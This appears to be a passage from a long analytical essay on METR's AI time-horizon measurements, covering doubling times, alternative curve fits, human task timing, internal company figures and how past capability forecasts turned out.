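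In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published a further update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, lies between January's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it is not a sign of further acceleration. The reported rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September fits this pace. It amounts to 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, although the two figures come from different task sets.

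METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the January task set, so the set could not have measured a 40-hour horizon. It was running short of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. The human times were also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest.

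A simplified case shows why the estimates become so uncertain. Suppose the only information about a model's limits is its results on tasks of around eight hours, and β is 0.8. The curve gives a horizon of 23 hours if the model succeeds on 70% of them, 32 hours at 75%, and 45 hours at 80%. With about 20 tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by about five percentage points, which lengthens the horizon by about 40%.

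### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data by replacing the logarithm with a flexible curve f, a spline that can level off but never fall:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − β · f(log₂ t),

where p is the probability of success and a is the ability of the AI system. The curve f is the same for all 26 systems, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. A second version of the model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and allows for the fact that related tasks tend to be hard or easy together.

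They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used as the test. Both versions predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% interval.

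The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 20-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI system than a typical 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

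The flat stretch can affect the recent doubling times because the trends that begin in 2023 and 2024 start inside it. If a system succeeds about equally often on 3-minute and 20-minute tasks, small changes in the data can change its horizon a lot. For example, if GPT-4's horizon had been 10 minutes instead of 3.5, the rise to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have been 5 doublings rather than 6.5.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores without converting them into minutes. After they shifted and rescaled the scores for the closest fit, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own, better-fitting curve matched METR's visibly less closely. METR's chart thus behaves like a chart of an ability score similar to the ECI, and the human times mainly determine how many points of ability correspond to a doubling of task length.

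The agreement depends on f being nearly straight over METR's range as a whole, even though part of the curve is flat. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those METR has now, and that a straight-line model would not reveal this. If one-week and one-month tasks were about equally hard for AI, the horizon could double twice with very little improvement in the systems.

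### Six percentage points per doubling

An even simpler calculation, using only the share of tasks each model completes, gives nearly the same chart. Across the models METR tested, the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points added to that share. Task lengths range from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, so if tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon adds about a seventeenth of them, or 6%, to those a model can complete. Steady gains in the share completed, which is an ordinary benchmark score, therefore appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

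The exponential trend is still an empirical finding, since it does not follow from the definition of the horizon. If the hardest tasks had taken people only a few minutes longer than the easiest, the same gains in score would have added minutes to the horizon instead of doubling it. METR measured the spread of task times by timing people, but it remains unclear whether the doubling reflects something about AI systems or about the way people work.

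Some critics favour the second explanation. They argue that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task:

t = e^(k(D − A)),

where D is the difficulty, A is the ability of the person and k is a constant. An AI system of capability C succeeds half the time when D equals C, so its horizon is

h = e^(k(C − A)).

If C rises by r units a month, the horizon doubles every ln 2/(kr) months. Linear progress in capability produces exponential growth in the horizon because the time people need grows exponentially with task difficulty.

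Studies of how long people take on tests and tasks give this account some support. Completion times tend to follow a log-normal distribution, so a slower person takes some multiple of a faster person's time rather than a fixed number of minutes more. METR found something similar with maintenance tasks from its own code. Its staff, who knew the code, did them about ten times as fast as contractors.

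The length of a task therefore depends on who is timed. If METR's staff were ten times as fast as its contractors on every task, timing the staff instead would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. But the doubling time would change if the advantage of expertise grew with difficulty. Suppose that experts take 1 minute on an easy task and 1 hour on a hard one, while novices take 2 minutes and 8 hours. Progress from the easy task to the hard one would then be 5.9 doublings in expert time and 7.9 in novice time. If the doubling time were seven months in expert time, it would be about five months in novice time for the same AI systems.

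### Hours as the price of work

Defenders of the time horizon can accept all this and reply that employers pay for hours. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour task costs $1,000 and a five-hour task $500, whatever makes one longer than the other. On this view, exponential growth in human time is what matters, because the difficulty scale D has no use outside psychology. If AI systems can do tasks that cost twice as much in human labour, something economically important has doubled.

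This is the best argument for treating human time as a real unit, and it holds for the price of a single task. But the value of a better model depends on all the tasks it is used for. Suppose an employee hands two-hour tasks to an AI system, spends a fifth of the normal time checking each result, and redoes the failures. With a two-hour horizon, the system succeeds half the time, so the employee saves 30% of the time. With a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.81, it succeeds 64% of the time and the saving is 44%. The doubling raises the saving by about half. It would matter more for much longer tasks, which the old system almost always failed, but delegating those might not be worthwhile with either system.

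METR's own studies of software developers show that the effect of AI tools on developers' speed can't be inferred from the time horizon alone. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the measured effect ranged from a slowdown of around 20% to a speed-up of around 20%, with many caveats.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple reason why success falls with task length. Imagine that an AI agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. If the rate of such mistakes is λ, the chance of finishing a task of length t without one is

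P = e^(−λt).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Setting P to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of ln 1.25/λ, or 0.223/λ. The rate λ cancels when we divide one by the other:

h₈₀/h₅₀ = 0.223/0.693 ≈ 0.32.

A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes.

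In this model, doubling the horizon means halving the rate of fatal mistakes. The chance of success on any given task rises to its square root, so 50% becomes 71% and 25% becomes 50%. This makes a doubling an attractive unit, because it describes the AI system's own behaviour and could be checked separately.

In METR's data, the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon than a constant hazard rate would predict. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, whereas a constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 0.07, though the 50% estimate was very uncertain and METR soon lowered it to about 12 hours.

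One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a two-hour task were an independent coin toss, all six attempts would have the same outcome about 3% of the time. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against roughly 60% if the attempts had been independent.

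The constant-hazard model can accommodate this if λ varies from task to task. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Averaging e^(−λt) over all tasks gives

P = h/(h + t),

which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, closer to GPT-5's 0.18, and a wider spread of hazards lowers the ratio further. The shape of METR's curve is thus compatible with agents that make mistakes at a constant rate, but the rate depends on the task. A longer horizon may mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes everywhere, or that it has learned to do some kinds of task that it always used to fail.

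The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. For a 137-minute horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon is two minutes under constant hazard and about half a minute under the logistic curve with β = 0.81. METR does not report 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

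### Other domains and messier work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That inference requires time horizons on METR's tasks to indicate how well AI can do other kinds of work.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 METR study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a domain with shorter horizons lags by a fixed amount of time. A domain where horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at four months per doubling and nearly four years at seven.

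In some domains, human time is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that Kwa and Cheng found only a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues' 2026 study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An easy question about an hour-long video may take a person longer than a question requiring subtle judgement about a short one.

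When human time predicts success poorly, β is small and the horizon is hard to interpret. Doubling h multiplies the odds of success by 2^β, so doubling the odds multiplies h by 2^(1/β). An improvement that doubles the odds on every task therefore lengthens the horizon 2.4 times if β is 0.8 and 32 times if β is 0.2. The 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon in the first case and about a thousandth in the second. Very fast growth in the horizon in a domain with a small β may reflect a modest improvement, and a horizon of several hours is a poor guide to which tasks the system can do.

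Even within software, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program may pass every test and still need hours of repair before a team can use it.

The November update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR can measure horizons most easily on those same tasks. The doubling times may therefore describe the kinds of work that improve fastest.

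### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In late 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how agents perform in the companies' own research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

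OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November sequel, looked at where agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If those two kinds of work took people equally long, then with a β of 0.81 their horizons would differ about 20-fold within a single company.

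Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of the same name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

OpenAI's figure of 46% implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. If OpenAI's staff were using models of about that strength, the benchmark horizon was about 17 times as long as the horizon for internal work. Naam cites gaps like this to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. He calculates that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

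His other ratios, 33 and 41, are smaller because they compare each company's work with the predicted horizon of the models it was using rather than that of the best models available. That choice alone changes the ratio by a factor of about four.

Critics say the ECI, from which Naam derives the predicted horizons, may not be the right measure. METR's own estimates partly support this objection. METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour in February. Reaching 26.7 hours by the start of September would have taken 4.7 doublings in seven months, far more than METR's trend implies. At one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would have been about 3.4 hours, or 17 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still large, but about the same as the gap at 50%.

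Differences in whose work is timed could explain much of a 17-fold gap. METR times people who are new to the project, and its contractors took about ten times as long as its staff on the same work. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own researchers, a task it counts as 12 minutes might count as two hours on METR's scale. METR's benchmark would then be a better guide to what a newly hired contractor could do than to what an experienced employee could do, as METR itself says.

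Another objection to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. This applies to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's work with the best model from any company, but not to the ratios of 33 and 41. The objection is hard to test because Anthropic has not published comparable figures on its internal work.

Critics also point out that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible, perhaps because the request is based on a mistake or the necessary data do not exist. METR removes faulty tasks from its set when it finds them, but ordinary work contains plenty. If 15% of internal tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a β of 0.81, this would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its original value, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible,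 the 80% horizon would be zero however capable the agent was, so comparisons at 50% are safer for real work.

A fixed share of impossible tasks would lower the internal horizon without changing its growth rate, so it cannot explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. A change in the mix of tasks could explain the slower growth. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that the agents were succeeding more often. If the two-hour tasks researchers delegated in October were harder than those in June, the internal horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents improved. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, until it has to replace them.

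## What a few years of data can show about the shape of a trend

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Some forecasters expect that pace to continue, while others expect a plateau or an acceleration, and all of them fit their curves to the same seven years of results.

### Ceilings that early data cannot reveal

Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and doubles every year. A logistic curve that begins the same way but has a ceiling K is

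h = Kx/(K + x).

While x is small compared with K, the fraction K/(K + x) is close to 1 and h is almost equal to x.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years the lowest value is only 14% below the highest. After ten years the highest is eleven times the lowest.

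Dividing the logistic curve h by the exponential x gives K/(K + x), or 1 − h/K, where K is the ceiling. The logistic curve is therefore 10% below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at half. An estimate of one model's horizon is too imprecise to show a 10% shortfall. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to 2.3 times it. A trend fitted to many models is more precise, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same points, and a slightly lower rate can account for much of the shortfall.

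A good straight-line fit on a logarithmic axis does not rule out a ceiling either. A line fitted to the logarithms of the last column for years 0 to 6 accounts for 99.7% of their variation, even though the curve has reached 39% of its ceiling by year 6. METR's original exponential trend accounted for 98%. Forecasters know that the ceiling for benchmark scores is near 100%, but nobody knows whether time horizons have a ceiling or where it would be.

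### A plateau at three and a half hours

In an appendix to its 2025 study, METR considered a logistic curve, which steepens until an inflection point and then begins to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) report in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's fit put this point far in the future. METR ruled out an early plateau on that basis but gave no figures for the comparison. In the main text, METR compared the exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better.

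Ge and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer data. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Their inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose its parameters to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Their method also gives the early models almost no weight. If the horizons are in minutes, as the sizes of the errors suggest, a curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2 would add less than 1 to the mean squared error, while a 20% miss on GPT-5 would add about 50. The sigmoid is in effect a fit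 to the models of 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about whether growth was exponential before then.

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models around June 2025 were o3, from April, and Grok 4, from July. According to tdo, their horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, respectively. Doubling those horizons gives a ceiling of around three and a half hours.

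Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in their data. Its horizon on the same set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the ceiling. This was weak evidence because the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. Even this was not quite decisive, because METR had changed its tasks in January and the change alone had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Adjusting 5.3 hours for a change of that size gives 3.4 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a reported horizon of about 40 hours, more than ten times the ceiling, and no plausible difference between task sets could explain that.

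### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b and r are sigmoids for base and reasoning ability, and r counts only for models with reasoning. The idea is that base models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the total growing. In the fit, base ability had its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

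They also prove a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Each factor adds about 1 to the growth rate before its inflection point and about 0 well after it, so k technologies together start with a growth rate near k and slow down step by step. Such a product can look exponential for a long time, but its growth rate can never rise, because the logarithm of every sigmoid bends downwards. The fitted model's growth rate can rise, because its reasoning factor is exactly 1 until reasoning models appear.

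Horizons soon overtook this forecast too. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to just under seven hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The general argument is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues say that growth will stop without new breakthroughs, and the growth of 2026 may have resulted from another breakthrough. But if any continued growth counts as a breakthrough, the theory can no longer be used to predict when a plateau will come. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They were partly right, although the exponential forecasts turned out to be too low. A later conference version has a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

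*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists their paper first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The others include United Nations forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling when they did not, and energy forecasts, which predicted year after year that growth in solar power would level off. These examples show that people often predict plateaus too early. However, the essay chose them because they failed, and the 120 technologies in Wagenvoort and colleagues' study did eventually level off. Knowing that a curve must eventually flatten gives almost no information about when it will.

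### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows how much depends on the choice of curve. This reanalysis used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time in a single step. Ability could grow along a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

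All four curves fitted METR's revised data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out observations differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals for the 125-year dates.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
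|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | – |

Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the threshold for fully automated programming. Reaching it from a one-month horizon means a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. At the 4.3 months per doubling that Moss estimates for the straight line, those doublings take just under four years. On the quadratic, they take about two. From Opus 4.5's five hours, 125 years of full-time work is more than 15 doublings away, whereas METR's record from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 covers six and a half.

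Moss considers the intervals in the table too narrow because they assume that the shape is right and that the human times are exact. The data do provide some evidence about shape. The power law could have curved either way, and the best fit curved upward, so Moss found no support for slower-than-exponential growth within that family. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

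Thomas Kwa of METR suggested that adding results from before 2023 would help tell the shapes apart, since strongly curved shapes probably fit those results badly. Moss added them, and the four shapes still scored within about three points of each other. All four fit poorly around a visible kink in the longer record.

Since the fits cannot show which shape is right, forecasters rely on arguments about mechanism. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) argues that the curve must eventually grow faster than any exponential, because an AI system that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. It adds that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this.

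Cotra describes how the length of tasks that AI agents can complete might start to grow faster. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely break a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records might therefore make progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because breaking a six-month project into such clean pieces might itself take two months. The argument is at least as plausible as the one for a plateau, but neither gives a date for the change.

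### Did progress speed up in 2024?

It should be easier to establish that a trend has changed pace than that it will. To test for past changes, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four metrics. It compared the curves by hindcasting, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, mainly on forecasts six months ahead.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held for four ways of selecting the models, including one that corrects for how often companies release them. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The two-line model also relies on hindsight,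 since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming.

A single straight line best predicted the fourth metric, which comes from the machine-learning test WeirdML. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results from the same test into task lengths, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people. It also finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, with task lengths doubling about every five months.

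Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, offers a different explanation for the kinks in the other metrics, which is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. METR's tasks come mainly from two collections. The shortest quarter are single steps, such as choosing the right file, and most of the others are complete small projects. Lewis points out that progress on METR's chart speeds up around when the best models had finished the single steps and were advancing through the projects.

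A project may be more sensitive to improvement than a single step, because it requires many steps in a row. If a project takes ten steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time, the project succeeds 35% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% raises the project's success rate to 60%. In log-odds, the project gains about 1.4 times as much as the single step. The same improvement in the models would therefore produce faster growth on projects, and the chart would bend upwards even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

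Lewis reports an odd result that fits this explanation. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% if all the short tasks it failed are counted as passes. This happens because METR fits one curve to both collections, and removing the failures on short tasks makes that curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The explanation also accounts for WeirdML, a single test whose content did not change in this way.

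In a reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve, and their ability scores still followed METR's trend almost exactly. But their model gives every task the same steepness, so it cannot test Lewis's mechanism. Moss's reanalysis gives each task its own steepness, and the kink was still visible when Moss added the older systems. This is some evidence that the acceleration was real, but it is not conclusive. Newer models pass most of the shortest tasks, so the steepness estimates for those tasks depend mainly on the old models.

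Lewis calls his analysis "far from conclusive" and notes that a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern. The two explanations imply different future trends. If the change came from joining two groups of tasks, it happened once, and the faster pace since then is the rate at which models advance through the second group.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

How far a forecast misses depends on whether the error is in the horizons or in their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that the horizons could plausibly be off by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time by less than 10%.

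A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the date of any milestone by a little over four months, however distant the milestone is. A 10% error in the doubling time has a smaller effect at first, but the effect grows. Four years contain 13.3 doublings of 3.6 months but only 12.1 of 3.96 months, which is also a difference of a factor of 2.3. After eight years the factor is more than five.

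Moss's estimates at 80% reliability are an extreme case of uncertainty about the level. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss calculated 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. Moss first accused METR of reporting the more flattering figure, then withdrew the accusation after Kwa explained that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks.

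Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's figure was low because it included tasks whose human times METR had guessed. From memory, only about 60% of those guesses fell within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 22, but even the full difference delays a one-month horizon by only 20 months on the exponential trend, from February 2029 to October 2030.

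The time horizon of a single model is harder to estimate now that models are outgrowing the test tasks. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, which reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress at the current pace.

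The slope is less robust to changes in how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR timed. By this definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The reason is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose the log-odds of success are a − βx for the AI system and c − γx for people, where x is the logarithm of task length. The two lines cross at

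x = (a − c)/(β − γ).

Each unit of improvement in a moves METR's horizon by 1/β and this crossing point by 1/(β − γ), so the crossing point moves β/(β − γ) times as fast. The two reported doubling times imply a ratio of 3.6, which would follow if people's success fell 72% as steeply as the AI system's. If the slopes became equal, the horizon defined by this crossing point would be infinite. The measure may suit someone who wants to know when AI will replace people on a given task, but its doubling time depends as much on human reliability as on progress in AI.

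### Applying the technology error formula

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly steps of past data:

K² · (τ + τ²/m) · (m − 1)/(m − 3).

The expected squared error of a forecast depends on the volatility, K, and on the length of the record, because both the trend and the volatility have to be estimated from it. For a forecast four years ahead, the expected squared error is 9.4K² with seven yearly steps of data and 4.6K² with forty. The standard error is the square root of this, so it is about 43% larger with METR's seven-year record than it would be with a forty-year one. Roughly half of that increase comes from the less certain trend and half from the less certain volatility.

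Testing more models within the same seven years would improve the estimate of K but not that of the slope, because the estimated slope depends only on the first and last points.

The 43% figure assumes that the AI and technology series have the same volatility and that both have a constant drift. The first assumption is far from true. When fitted to eight horizons from METR's original series, from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the random walk has a drift of about 1.34 a year and a volatility of roughly 0.65, after allowing for the uneven gaps between models, compared with a volatility of 0.15 for solar modules.

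But time horizons also grow much faster than solar costs fall. Press accounts of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, and transistors about 1.6-fold. These rates describe different quantities, so comparing them directly means little. The ratio of volatility to drift is more informative because it stays the same when the logarithmic scale is stretched or shrunk. It is about 0.5 for time horizons, 0.5 for transistors, 1.0 for DNA sequencing and 1.5 for solar modules. Relative to its speed, the horizon trend has been about as steady as the transistor trend, and steadier than Farmer and Lafond's line would predict for something so fast.

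With these values, the formula gives a four-year forecast a standard error of 2.0 in the logarithm of the horizon, or a factor of about seven in either direction. The calculation leaves out autocorrelation, which would increase the error.

Whether the drift is constant matters more. Horizons would grow about 210-fold in four years at a drift of 1.34 natural log units a year, and 10,000-fold if they grew tenfold a year. These forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 50, far more than the formula's standard error for either one.

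The logarithm of the horizon grew by about 1.2 a year from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and by about 2.4 a year from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A random walk with constant drift can speed up like this by chance. With a volatility of 0.65, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.6, so the difference is about two standard errors. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference between two periods fixed in advance, but it is easier to find one when the periods are chosen after looking at the data. The horizon record alone therefore makes a constant drift doubtful but does not rule it out.

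Outside evidence also points to a change. Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included the first reasoning models. If the drift is rising, the oldest data make a forecast worse, and the forecaster has to use a shorter record. Using only the two and a half years to September 2026 would raise the bracket in the formula from 6.3 to 10.4 and the standard error by about 30%, not counting the added uncertainty from estimating the volatility. Farmer and Lafond faced less of this problem because their forecasts kept improving as they added older data.

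### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025, METR's trend started from a time horizon of about one hour and doubled every seven months, which implied six hours by September 2026. METR also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, which would have meant 13 to 69 hours. This was the better forecast, although *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calls the note speculative because it rested on six data points.

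Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's page about GPT-5 read the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, as predicting a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would get there by then, and none did.

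| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, for Sept 2026 | 6 hours | about 40 hours | 6.5 times too low |
| Fast scenario recalled by Greenblatt, for Aug 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 times too high |
| *AI 2027* curve at 80% reliability, for end of 2025 | 4 hours | 42 minutes | 6 times too high |
| Sigmoid by Ge and colleagues, ceiling | about 3.5 hours | about 40 hours by Sept 2026 | at least 11 times too low |
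| Cotra's median, for end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by Sept 2026 | at least 1.7 times too low |

People often chose to discuss these forecasts because they had missed, so their average error is probably larger than that of forecasts in general. The errors went in both directions. Some people expected an acceleration in 2025, which was too early, while others were too cautious in assuming that the old pace would continue in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by September 2026. Horizons had doubled about three times in the ten months since Opus 4.5, from about five hours to about 40.

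Cotra's January forecast allows a fairer test because it is the only one of these with stated probabilities. Its median is 24 hours, and its 20th and 80th percentiles are 15 and 40 hours. If the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, those percentiles lie 0.84 standard deviations from the median, so the standard deviation is about 0.6. The formula based on past technologies gives 0.7 for a one-year forecast from seven years of data with a volatility of 0.65, before allowing for uncertainty about the volatility itself. Cotra therefore expected an error close to the size that the formula gives.

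The forecast was low because its median assumed a pace only slightly faster than the long-run trend. The horizon reached the forecast's 80th percentile in September, almost four months before the end of December. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 85 hours by then, or 1.8 of the formula's standard deviations above the median. In March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

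## Chess and Go ratings over several decades

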